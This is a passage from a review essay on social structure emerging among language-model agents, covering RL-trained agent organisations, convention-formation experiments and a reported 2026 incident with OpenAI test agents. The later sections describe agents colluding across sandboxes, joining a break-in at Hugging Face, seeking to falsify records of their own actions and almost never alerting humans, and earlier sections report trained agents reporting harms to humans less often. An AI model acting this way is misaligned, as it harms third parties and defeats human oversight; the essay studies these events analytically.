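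The agents' communication also doesn't follow a tree closely. The number of pairs that exchange direct messages grows in proportion to the number of specialists, as it would around a hub. But when the number of specialists doubles, agents read each other's traces about 3.7 times as often, close to the fourfold increase expected if every agent read every other agent's traces. In large teams, the share of specialists' time spent coordinating with other specialists rose from 4.7% to about 12% during training. Some of this was presumably contact with leads, because the measure counts leads as specialists. Still, there is no sign in these figures that organisations were learning to communicate less.

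Another possible explanation is that agents who write parts of one program at the same time can make incompatible decisions, which a single builder avoids. This would explain why leads mostly build, and why lead roles reportedly grew in software in particular. In economic models of hierarchy, such as Roy Radner's, managers mainly summarise their subordinates' work, which Avalon's leads did not do.

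Sixteen organisations attempted each task, so researchers could use the training data to compare the rewards of those with and without a lead. This could help to show whether leads improved the score. Zarov and colleagues made this kind of comparison for coordination time and found that moderate amounts were associated with the highest rewards, though the differences were small. They report no such comparison for leads and say that the contribution of each organisational practice remains unresolved. A rerun in which the CEO could not appoint leads would test their effect more directly.

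### Better scores or faster work?

On IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, a benchmark of difficult mathematical proofs, an organisation with a budget of eight hires scored 39.0% and a single agent scored 23.8%. Because an organisation uses far more tokens, the researchers also tested one agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In another comparison, eight agents worked independently and a ninth chose among their answers.

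| Benchmark | One agent | Eight hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (hard coding tasks) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

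Organisation itself therefore contributed almost nothing to the proof result. Across the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, the single agent given as many tokens as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the combined gain. Counting only these benchmarks favours the organisation, because it excludes those where the organisation lost. Across all 14 benchmarks with this comparison, the agent with equal tokens recovered about nine tenths of the combined gain.

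Speed is the clearer advantage. The organisation reached scores similar to those of the single agent with equal tokens in about a third of the time, calculated without delays from busy servers. It also took just over half as long as the independent agents. A deadline rewards speed, so training could reinforce parallel work even where it did not improve the final answer.

On the coding benchmarks, organisations with eight hires gained 0.6 points on ProgramBench and nothing on the other two. Yet lead roles spread in software tasks. Leads may help in the training environments, which involve longer projects than most of these benchmarks. On EdgeBench, a set of open-ended research and engineering tasks lasting up to 12 hours, organisations with two or four hires finished slightly ahead of a single agent, and those with eight finished slightly behind. These results do not strongly support the idea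 that leads spread because they raised the reward.

### Training only the chief, or having none

In Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one orchestrator agent splits a task among subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that the system can have up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Reinforcement learning trains the orchestrator but doesn't change the subagents' weights. Early in training, the orchestrator gets extra reward for launching subagents in parallel and for work they finish, but these bonuses shrink to zero. Avalon's penalty for unfilled places is a similar incentive. Kimi's designers also count critical steps, the steps on the longest chain of dependent work, so that the orchestrator gains nothing from subagents that save no time.

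According to Zarov and colleagues, Kimi's designers froze the subagents because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result, and because training them all together was unstable. Joint training worked for Avalon without a solution to the credit problem, although it needed large batches of attempts. Avalon's new structure may not have required joint training. The CEO writes the job titles and most of the opening plan, so training the CEO alone might have produced the same leads and verifiers. But whom specialists consult and whether they offer help also depend on the specialists. Training a version of Avalon with frozen specialists would show which parts of the structure depend on training them.

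In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model, with no chief or assigned roles. They rewarded the whole team if any member found the answer, minus a small penalty for token use. In one task, each agent received a private number and the team had to list all four in order. The agents started without demonstrations, although the prompt included an example of a message to everyone. Early in training, about half the teams had a member that never shared its number. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled on each agent sending one message to everyone.

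The researchers compared success rates with and without the practice that spread, a comparison missing for Avalon's leads. Early in training, teams that used one broadcast per agent succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that used direct messages on the same problem, so broadcasting, the practice that spread, earned more reward. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, agents learned to wait for others' numbers and often never sent their own. These teams succeeded in 13% of attempts, compared with 93% under the shared reward.

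No leader emerged in this task, and the agents sent about the same number of messages each. A hub would have saved little, because it would only have meant three agents sending their numbers to the fourth instead of all four broadcasting. The agents were also identical and had random names, so they would have had to agree on which of them was the hub.

In a second task, agents learned to divide up the search of a branching maze, with each agent exploring its own copy. Teams that could communicate succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was, while teams that could not tended to try the first door and did much worse when the exit was behind the third. But before reinforcement learning, the designers had shown the model scripted explorers that announced which branch they were taking and reported dead ends, so the demonstrations already contained this division of labour. Reinforcement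 learning made it more effective. Without the demonstrations, teams had no significant advantage over four agents searching alone.

Jha and colleagues criticise Avalon for building in a CEO, penalising small organisations and not separating the effects of demonstrations from those of reinforcement learning. Their own experiments avoid all three problems but cover only two simple tasks, with one training run per condition. That is too little to show whether large teams on long projects would develop a leader without being assigned one.

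### Refusing harmful acts without reporting them

Training also changed how the agents dealt with people outside the organisation. Zarov and colleagues tested ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200, in three scenarios. Agents could take control from a human committee, sign a doctored safety report, or join a cyberattack to get credit for an unsolvable task. They could also report the problem to humans.

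| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent did it | All runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No agent did it | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150 |

Agents still refused nearly always, but reporting fell and did not recover in two of the three scenarios. In the cyberattack scenario, agents thought of alerting the evaluation team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, so most of the decline cannot come from failing to think of it. This share dropped to 70% at step 200.

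The researchers call the pattern "insularity" and suggest that it developed because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the organisation, but they did not test this explanation. The recovery in the safety-report scenario also needs explaining, because external reports went unrewarded throughout training. The explanation would be more convincing if reporting stayed high in a run that rewarded it. Reinforcement learning on tasks that never call for reporting might reduce reporting in any model, so training a single agent on the same tasks would show whether the decline depends on the organisation or the shared reward.

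Training on a shared reward did not make the agents more willing to trust one another in other games either. In a stag hunt, eight agents each choose between a guaranteed payoff and a larger one that requires at least six of them to cooperate. The share that cooperated fell from 98% to 56% during training, and agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff to justify their choice. In a game where agents contribute to a common fund, average contributions rose to 81% of what the agents had, dropped to 31% by step 150, and ended at about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

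Teammates always received the same reward during training, so agents never had to account for a teammate that might gain by not cooperating. This may be why cooperation within organisations did not carry over to games where agents have separate payoffs and no means of enforcement.

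## Language-model agents that are prompted but not trained together

Avalon's organisations changed because reinforcement learning kept changing the model's weights. Most groups of language-model agents are not trained this way, so any social structure they develop must come from the model's earlier training, the prompts, or the agents' interactions during the run. Some of these groups also have no task, so they can show whether structure develops without a task reward.

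### Agreement without a reward

In the simplest experiments, agents choose between two meaningless options. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, started with groups split evenly between two options, such as "k" and "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents and the option each supported, then chose which to support. The agents had no memory, earned no reward and were not prompted to agree.

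Let *m* be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first option is close to

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If 60% of the group supports the first option, *m* is 0.2, and β has the following effect.

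| Majority force β | Chance that the next agent joins the 60% majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |

With β = 1, the majority tends to stay the same size, and with a higher β it tends to grow. But it may never become unanimous, because even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). If each of *N* agents chooses once, about *N* × e^(−2β) of them dissent on average, which is less than one only if β is above (ln *N*)/2. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

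For most models, β falls as the group grows, which limits how many agents can readily agree. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement with 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

The study reached a wider audience in August 2026, after *Science Advances* published it. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) reports the comparison with the 150 to 300 people who can supposedly maintain a stable social network. Öz cautions that people coordinate through relationships and shared goals, while these agents only read a list of choices. De Marzo told Öz that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

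Agreement in these groups does not depend on a reward. The prompt gives each agent almost nothing to base its answer on except the other agents' choices. The prompt also calls the other agents "friends", but rewording it, including replacing "friends" with "people", made little difference to the most capable models. Earlier training apparently gave the agents a tendency to follow the majority, which they act on when the prompt shows them what the others chose.

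Little social structure emerges, because agents without memory cannot form ties or keep roles. When 150 Llama agents failed to agree, the researchers divided them by the option they supported and started again, repeating this until the groups were small enough to stop splitting. The researchers' rule therefore created the groups, although the splits followed the agents' own disagreements.

### Conventions and the habits of a model

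By contrast, agents in the experiment that Barrie and Törnberg disputed earned points for choosing the same letter as a partner. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed each agent its last five rounds and asked it to maximise its own points, but did not mention a larger group. Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters settled on one letter within about 15 rounds on three of the four models. Groups of 200 also agreed.

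*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the experiment cannot show where the norms of language models come from, because payoffs for matching reliably produce conventions anyway. But every letter earns the same payoff, so the payoffs do not explain which letter wins. If the models treated all letters alike, each would win about equally often. Some letters won far more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed between models.

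The agents' individual preferences explain part of this. When agents could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A first, and the groups settled on it. But groups also favoured particular letters when their agents' first choices were evenly spread.

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in groups choosing between only two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose each about half the time in the first round. In the second round, they nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, whichever letter it was. The bias appeared after two mismatches in a row, when an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Over all the likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the time in their third round. M's lead then grew because agents succeeded with it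 more often and repeated it.

A bias of this size matters more in a large group. If every agent independently chose M with a probability of 56.3%, fewer agents would choose M than Q in about 20% of groups of 24, 3% of groups of 200 and fewer than one in 30,000 groups of 1,000. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a follow-up in which Flint and colleagues extracted choice probabilities from four models and used them to simulate large populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word, which fits this reasoning.

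In small groups, which convention wins depends partly on the history of the run, but in large groups the model's existing biases can be enough to determine it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* does not count such a regularity as a norm, because reruns never produce a different one. Still, nobody chose the winning convention, and testing agents' first choices would not necessarily reveal it. The bias comes from earlier training, but agents have to interact repeatedly before a slight bias leads to unanimity.

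The models' tendencies also affect how firmly a convention holds. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had settled on one letter, added agents that always used the other, and measured what share it took to convert the group. The share ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents that had settled on the weaker letter abandoned it without any such agents. The Llama 3 70B agents remembered only three rounds and the others five, and a shorter memory probably makes a group easier to convert, so these figures don't compare the models cleanly.

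### Lasting pairs in a world without goals

Agents have to remember one another to form ties. Alisch and colleagues gave each of 50 agents a persona and a memory that the agent wrote itself. The agents could post publicly, send private messages or talk in group workspaces. They had no task and no assigned partners. An agent woke when it received a notification or after 30 minutes without activity, and could then read, write or do nothing. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting state, using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for every agent.

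Contact was broad in the first hours and then narrowed in every run. The researchers count a pair as lasting if it has been in contact for seven consecutive hours. Reading another agent's post counts as contact, so a lasting pair need not be in constant conversation. A pair that has been in contact for less than seven hours has a 57% chance of losing contact in the next hour and a 4% chance of becoming a lasting pair. A lasting pair has an 81% chance of staying in contact for another hour. These rates imply that a lasting pair typically has about 11 continuous hours of contact, in a world that ran for at least 65 hours.

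About 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became lasting pairs in each run. Some of the same pairs formed in multiple runs, and the table compares how often this happened in the actual runs and under the two kinds of null model described earlier.

| Runs in which the pair lasted | Pairs observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected if each agent keeps its number of lasting partners |
|---|---|---|---|
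| 2 or more | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| 3 or more | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 or more | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 or more | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Differences in sociability explain nearly all of the excess at three or more runs. At four or more, they explain about half of the pairs, leaving roughly 11 unexplained. The excess is statistically significant but involves a small part of the network. It disappears if four consecutive hours count as lasting, but remains at every threshold from five to ten hours.

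### Do other models form the same kind of ties?

The result did not carry over to other setups. When Alisch and colleagues ran the same personas ten times on Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more runs, although the stricter null model predicted 1.9 such pairs. If the excess had been as large as the original one, there would have been about 3.7 such pairs on average and about a 2% chance of seeing none.

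Three other sets of personas, run five times each, also showed no excess over the stricter null model. This is weaker evidence, because random samples of five runs from the original setup usually don't show the effect either.

How much agents narrowed their contacts also depended on the model. Of the 49 other agents, each kept an average of 3.2 as lasting partners in the original setup, 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the last two figures come from one run each. The Gemini agents therefore did not settle into small circles. Alisch and colleagues also expect agents with a shared task to keep more contacts than agents with no goal.

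It is not clear why particular pairs re-formed. Similar personalities did not predict which pairs would last. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first exchange became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the average hourly rate, but knowing this barely improved predictions that already used how much the two agents communicated during that first contact. Pairs may also have re-formed because the same agents tended to meet first, since every run began with identical schedules as well as identical personas. Shuffling the schedules would test this.

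### Does a tie belong to the persona or the memory?

Alisch and colleagues separated the effects of persona and experience by swapping personas and memories between agents. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a separate run, then tested copies of the agents outside the running world. On a scale where higher values mean further from the ordinary population, ordinary agents averaged 0.19 and the authoritarian agent 0.90. Ordinary personas with the authoritarian agent's memory averaged 0.60, and the authoritarian persona with ordinary memories scored 0.57. Either the authoritarian agent's persona or its memory was therefore enough to move an agent more than half the distance from the ordinary average to the authoritarian agent's score. All 20 comparisons used the same authoritarian agent, so the relative effects of persona and memory might differ with another one.

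Swaps made inside the running world are more informative about ties. The researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but left their personas in place. In a control run without the swap, Leonard's lasting partner, Mary, sent 574 directed messages to Leonard's account in 24 hours. After the swap, Mary sent none to Leonard's account and 30 to Jacquelynn's, which now held Leonard's memory. Jacquelynn's account sent 53 directed messages in the control run and 1,148 after the swap, 37% of which went to Leonard's former partners.

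In this case, the relationship mostly moved with the memory. This meets Boschetti and Gray's test of control, because changing what one agent remembered changed how another agent treated it. Part of the relationship stayed with the accounts, since each account kept its list of followed agents and Leonard's old account kept answering Mary's posts. When the researchers swapped the personas instead, the two agents' activity levels changed, but their preference for public posts or private messages barely changed.

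The memory exists only because of what happened during the run, so this tie came from interaction and did not just restate the personas. It also formed without a task reward. However, the evidence is one exchange over one day, and it does not show how many of the other ties would change in the same way.

### Roles that last for one task

Agents can also divide work without any training on the result. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) gave groups of 4 to 256 agents written assignments, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, and compared ways of organising the agents in about 25,000 runs on eight models. A separate language model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

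| Arrangement | What an agent knows when it starts work | Score, 8 agents on GPT-4.1-mini | Score, 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns roles | Its assigned role | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Agents choose roles in a fixed order | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Agents announce intentions, then choose | The others' intentions | 0.510 | not reported |
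| Agents choose at the same time | Roles from previous tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

Dochkina concludes that groups do best when a little structure is imposed on them and agents choose their own roles. The fixed order solves the problem of the two-job game because an agent that chooses later can take a job that is still unfilled.

However, agents in the fixed order can see earlier agents' finished work as well as choose their own roles, whereas agents under the coordinator work in parallel and cannot build on one another's results. The comparison did not include a group with a fixed order and assigned roles, which would have separated the benefit of free choice from the benefit of seeing finished work.

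Another of Dochkina's experiments suggests that free choice of roles matters less. With eight agents in a different arrangement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Dochkina infers that weaker models need assigned roles. Yet GLM-5 scored 12% higher under the fixed order than under a coordinator, so seeing earlier work probably accounts for much of that gain. Dochkina also acknowledges that the grading model may give longer answers higher scores.

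The groups of eight used 5,006 different role names in total. Groups of 64 used only four more, and different names can describe the same job, so the count is a poor measure of how finely the agents divided the work. Agents could also withdraw from a task. In one experiment with a fixed order, 38 of the 60 agents that did not contribute had chosen to withdraw.

None of this produced lasting roles. The agents chose new roles for each task, and in groups of 64, more than half of the role names occurred only once. Keeping a role would have given them no advantage, since a language model can switch from architect to analyst without retraining and gains no skill by repeating a job.

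Roles did persist in experiments where agents built up skill profiles and received work that matched those profiles. An index of role stability was 0.75 for groups of four and 0.91 for groups of 64. In these experiments, the designers had built in the link between one task and the next. The comparison suggests that a task is enough to make prompted agents divide their work, but that roles last only if something also carries over between tasks.

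### Families and moral judgement built into the agents

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, specified much more of the agents' social behaviour. They wanted to reproduce a pattern that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong observed in rural China, in which obligation and cooperation weaken from close kin outwards to strangers. Eighteen agents produced three resources for 30 rounds. Twelve of them belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no relatives.

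After each round, every agent is prompted to rate the others' actions on five emotional dimensions and to judge each agent's overall conduct. The agent then updates an "identity level" for every other agent, from 1 to 5 (the greatest trust and closeness), and plans its next round accordingly. No prompt mentions Fei's theory.

The software also sorts agents into communities. It links two agents with a probability of

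0.1 × (average identity level − 1) + a random number between 0 and 0.3.

A pair at level 5 has a 55% chance of a link on average, compared with 35% for a pair at level 3. Relatives start at higher levels than other pairs. Agents discuss and propose work within their own community, so the sorting rule limits whom they can address.

Only 6.9% of the proposals went from one family to the other, compared with a little under 25% if agents had addressed everyone equally often. But the families, the higher starting levels and the sorting rule all make this result more likely. A run with the emotional and moral prompts but no families would show whether those prompts can create inner and outer circles.

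Ji and colleagues also report that authority emerged. They measure an agent's authority by how closely other agents' final choices match what it proposed to them, and find that the strongest predictor is the number of proposals it makes. Part of this relationship follows from the definition, because an agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero. An agent can also score highly by proposing what others were going to do anyway.

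The measure of specialisation has a similar problem. An agent with equal skills and equal preferences that spent the same time on all three resources would get the highest score without specialising in anything. Agents also improve at whatever they spend time on, which gives them a direct incentive to specialise.

Ji and colleagues then removed the emotional ratings, moral judgements and identity levels. The specialisation score stayed at about 0.98, but the authority score fell from 0.19 to 0.06. Proposals between families fell from 6.9% to 0.7%, and agents made more plans for themselves alone. The researchers conclude that the relational structure comes from the agents' architecture and not from habits of the underlying model. The ablation supports this, but the designers specified the architecture, so the structure is less of a side effect.

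Agreement between models is also weaker evidence here than it seems. The table comparing the full and reduced agents lists identical figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on specialisation, coordination, proposals between families and authority. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results on all four.

### Agents with nothing at stake

Downes and colleagues doubt that language-model agents can develop certain kinds of social structure at all, because the models learned from text and had nothing at stake. They add that text shows what people did but seldom what would have happened otherwise, so it gives a model an incomplete picture of people's incentives.

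Downes and colleagues apply the objection to cooperation, bargaining, sanctioning and the formation of norms, because in these an agent can gain at the group's expense. They accept that conventions and the spread of opinions require only that agents respond to one another, which fixed models can do. On this view, the letters in Ashery's experiment are real conventions, but cooperation among relatives in Ji's simulation imitates a pattern from text.

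Downes and colleagues cite, among other evidence, the finding that Llama-3-8B had a stronger tendency to cooperate before instruction training than after it. This suggests that the tendency comes from the text the model was first trained on rather than from later training to be helpful, though the finding covers only one model and one game.

Downes and colleagues ran a pilot in which 540 agents drew on a common stock. Some agents needed a reserve to survive, while for others withdrawals had no lasting effect. In the last of eight periods, Claude agents without a reserve took 17.7 units more than their mid-game average, and those with a reserve took 6.0 more. For Llama agents, the increases were 9.2 without a reserve and 0.6 with one. Downes and colleagues interpret the jump as agents abandoning a cooperative script once its reasoning no longer applies. But an agent with a real interest in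 its own share would also take more in the last period, because restraint protects the stock for later periods and none remained.

The agents also gave unusually uniform answers. Without a reserve, 92% to 100% of each model's agents said they would take less if others took more. In a comparable human experiment, about 30% of people were free riders. However, every agent in a condition received the same prompt, while human participants have different histories and preferences. The uniformity may show only that 60 copies of a model resemble one another. Downes and colleagues propose testing this with varied personas.

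The most serious flaw, which they admit, is that the game contained no real dilemma, so the absence of free riders is uninformative. Even an empty stock always recovered to 30 units, so the agents could not exhaust it. The 13 Claude agents that ran out of reserve had taken an average of 13.4 units per period, just below the 13.75 they needed to survive. This does not necessarily show indifference to their own survival, because the agents had read about a shared stock that could collapse and had little way of knowing that it never would.

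The reserve did change what some agents said they would do. Llama agents without a reserve planned to take 30 units or more if others took little. Those with a reserve planned to take about 18, slightly more than they needed. Downes and colleagues do not regard this as proof that the agents had a stake, because the prompt also gave them new arithmetic to follow. A test that reported the same balance but did not remove agents that ran out would distinguish the two explanations.

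A fixed model can react to a shrinking balance, but nothing that happens to it changes its policy. Downes and colleagues therefore propose using games where interests conflict to compare fixed models, fixed models that face lasting consequences, and models trained on the consequences of their own interactions. They predict that only the trained models will produce a human-like mixture of cooperators, free riders and punishers. Avalon cannot test this prediction, because its agents always shared a single reward.

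## OpenAI's isolated agents and their message board, 2026

The groups of language-model agents described so far were all meant to interact. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and formed an organisation. They were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called the flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, and had not asked them to help one another.

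The agents passed messages through a shared software service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Over five days they also developed shared customs, and some became coordinators who handed out work or recruiters who found volunteers for risky experiments.

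*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs this history from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had far too much material to read themselves, so agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the break-in. The investigators warn that the analysing agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The paper's counts of roles and motives are therefore less trustworthy than the messages themselves.

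### From a request for help to a shared way of writing

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal the flag. It had also noticed traces of other agents at work, so it left a short message asking for ideas.

| Time in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8th, 23:00 | PHASEONE10841 posts the first message |
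| 9th, 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9th, 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 9th, morning | The agent that will become the main coordinator arrives |
| 9th, 21:13 | An agent opens the first known mailbox, which nobody uses |
| 10th, about 02:00 | A second agent invents the mailbox again |
| 10th, about 10:00 | Another agent copies the idea |
| 11th, afternoon | Most agents on the board are working on a single project |
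| 12th, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running, including the coordinators of that project |
| 13th, 07:33 | An agent posts the first key for signing messages |

Other agents in the same test had set up a different board about five hours before the first message, but far fewer agents used it. PHASEONE10841 didn't know about that board. It also apparently didn't realise that it had inspired the other agents on its own board, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

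The agents soon used a common format for their messages. Each message began with "zz", then the type of message (such as question, answer or idea) and usually the sender's name. A question often ended with the heading under which the sender would look for replies. The agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put messages at the top. PHASEONE10841 may have taken the letters from an existing entry whose name happened to begin with them.

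Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by type, leaving out about 5,200 shared files.

| Type of message | Number, 7–13 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas, including replies | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as assignments and holds | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The second-to-last row probably understates how much the agents directed one another, because the sorting relied on each message's opening word. For example, one assignment from the main coordinator opens as a reply, so this method would count it as information.

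Many agents found others with the same task and teamed up with them. Their names often reflected the shared task. Agents 23619B, 23619E and 23619F, for instance, seem to have all had task 23619. Agents with different tasks then joined larger projects, with dozens or hundreds of members, to find a general way to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve.

### A custom that failed before it spread

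With thousands of messages in one list, an agent could easily miss a reply. On 9 July, an agent called AIC71C created a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, and announced this on the board, but nobody ever wrote there. About five hours later, 23619E had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first attempt. It noted that this was not the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one. A few minutes later, it wanted to answer 23619B but found that 23619B had no mailbox, so it posted in the main list.

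Five hours later, 23619B wrote to 23619E's mailbox, and it later opened its own. The first clear case of copying involved a third agent's mailbox. Seven minutes after it appeared, another agent inspected it, reasoned that the list inside would be shorter than the main one, and set up a mailbox in the same form. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had gone through mailboxes.

A mailbox is useful only if other agents write to it. 23619E had partners with the same task and a reason to keep corresponding, which may be why its mailbox succeeded where AIC71C's had failed, though two cases are too few to establish this. The mailbox's adoption resembles the spread of a convention in the letter-choosing groups of Ashery and colleagues, except that the mailbox also had an advantage over the custom it replaced.

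### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents that share files can ruin one another's work. The agents began to declare an "owner" for a shared resource, post HOLD when others should wait, and announce plans that anyone could VETO.

In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore the file, because that would break the single-writer rule. It recalled that another agent had once waited for a set time before acting in an emergency, so it announced a countdown. Nobody objected, and D restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D and held off making changes.

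At other times the rules were useless. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another asked for a hold, then found that somebody had changed its work anyway. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent complains that a third party's programs kept blocking its team's queue and that their owner had ignored requests to pause.

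An agent in a hurry can gain by ignoring these holds, so they are not conventions like passing on the left. They also lack the sanctions that would make them full norms. Agents complained when someone broke a hold, but neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI describes a penalty for doing so. OpenAI does report that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, but those agents were opposing what the group was doing, not enforcing its rules.

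The agents also treated the group as an authority on what was allowed. One agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. Among the 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to. Avalon's organisations had also become less likely during training to report problems to humans.

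Anyone could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. About half an hour later, an agent called CDA23 introduced digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check with a matching public key. Within two and a half hours, 19 agents had published keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages.

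CDA23 was coordinating other agents at the time, and Wijk and colleagues think it wanted a way to prove who had issued an order. The signatures showed only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed order without checking it. After the period under investigation, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and picked up the practice of signing from the old messages alone. Newcomers in Rachum's pecking orders, by contrast, learned the existing arrangement from how experienced agents treated them.

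### How one agent became a coordinator

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself to PHASEONE10841. It had the same task but a much larger remaining budget, so it could work for far longer. OpenAI redacted part of its name, so Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big]. It asked for its predecessor's notes and promised to give credit. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

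PHASEONE[big] noticed that many agents were duplicating one another's work and decided to delegate. By 13:00 that day it had handed out 31 assignments, and it eventually sent hundreds. It named "owners" for projects, who often passed parts of the work to other agents.

While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% two days later, when other coordinators had become more active. Wijk and colleagues consider these figures uncertain because they had to combine two ways of recognising an assignment. Even 5% is a lot for one agent, since an equal share would be 1% if only 100 agents were giving assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

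This was a hierarchy in that some agents took assignments from others, but PHASEONE[big] sent only about 10% of the assignments. Another agent, JAN183411, became a leading coordinator of the break-in after making an important breakthrough, and CDA23 coordinated much of the work on 13 July. By contrast, one agent wrote more than half of the instructions in the five-agent team that Wang and colleagues described.

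Some evidence suggests that the coordinators had real authority. When JAN183411 told the others to hold, one agent reasoned that it had to respect this and wait for permission to continue. Another agent had stopped because it doubted it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When a peer posted GO with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and dropped its objection.

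But most agents joined projects without being ordered to. Wijk and colleagues had their assistants classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the break-in during the peak hour for joining, on the morning of 11 July. Of these, 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, while an assignment or the division of labour was a motive for only 25. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, the coordinators mainly decided who did what among agents that already wanted to take part.

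A large budget was not enough to make an agent a coordinator. EARLY[big] also had a very large budget left, but it ended up as a volunteer in an experiment that others had planned. PHASEONE[big] had its predecessor's notes as well as a large budget, and it arrived while the group was still small, so it had more information than most agents about which problems were open and who was working on them. Because PHASEONE[big] had all three advantages, their effects can't be separated from this history alone.

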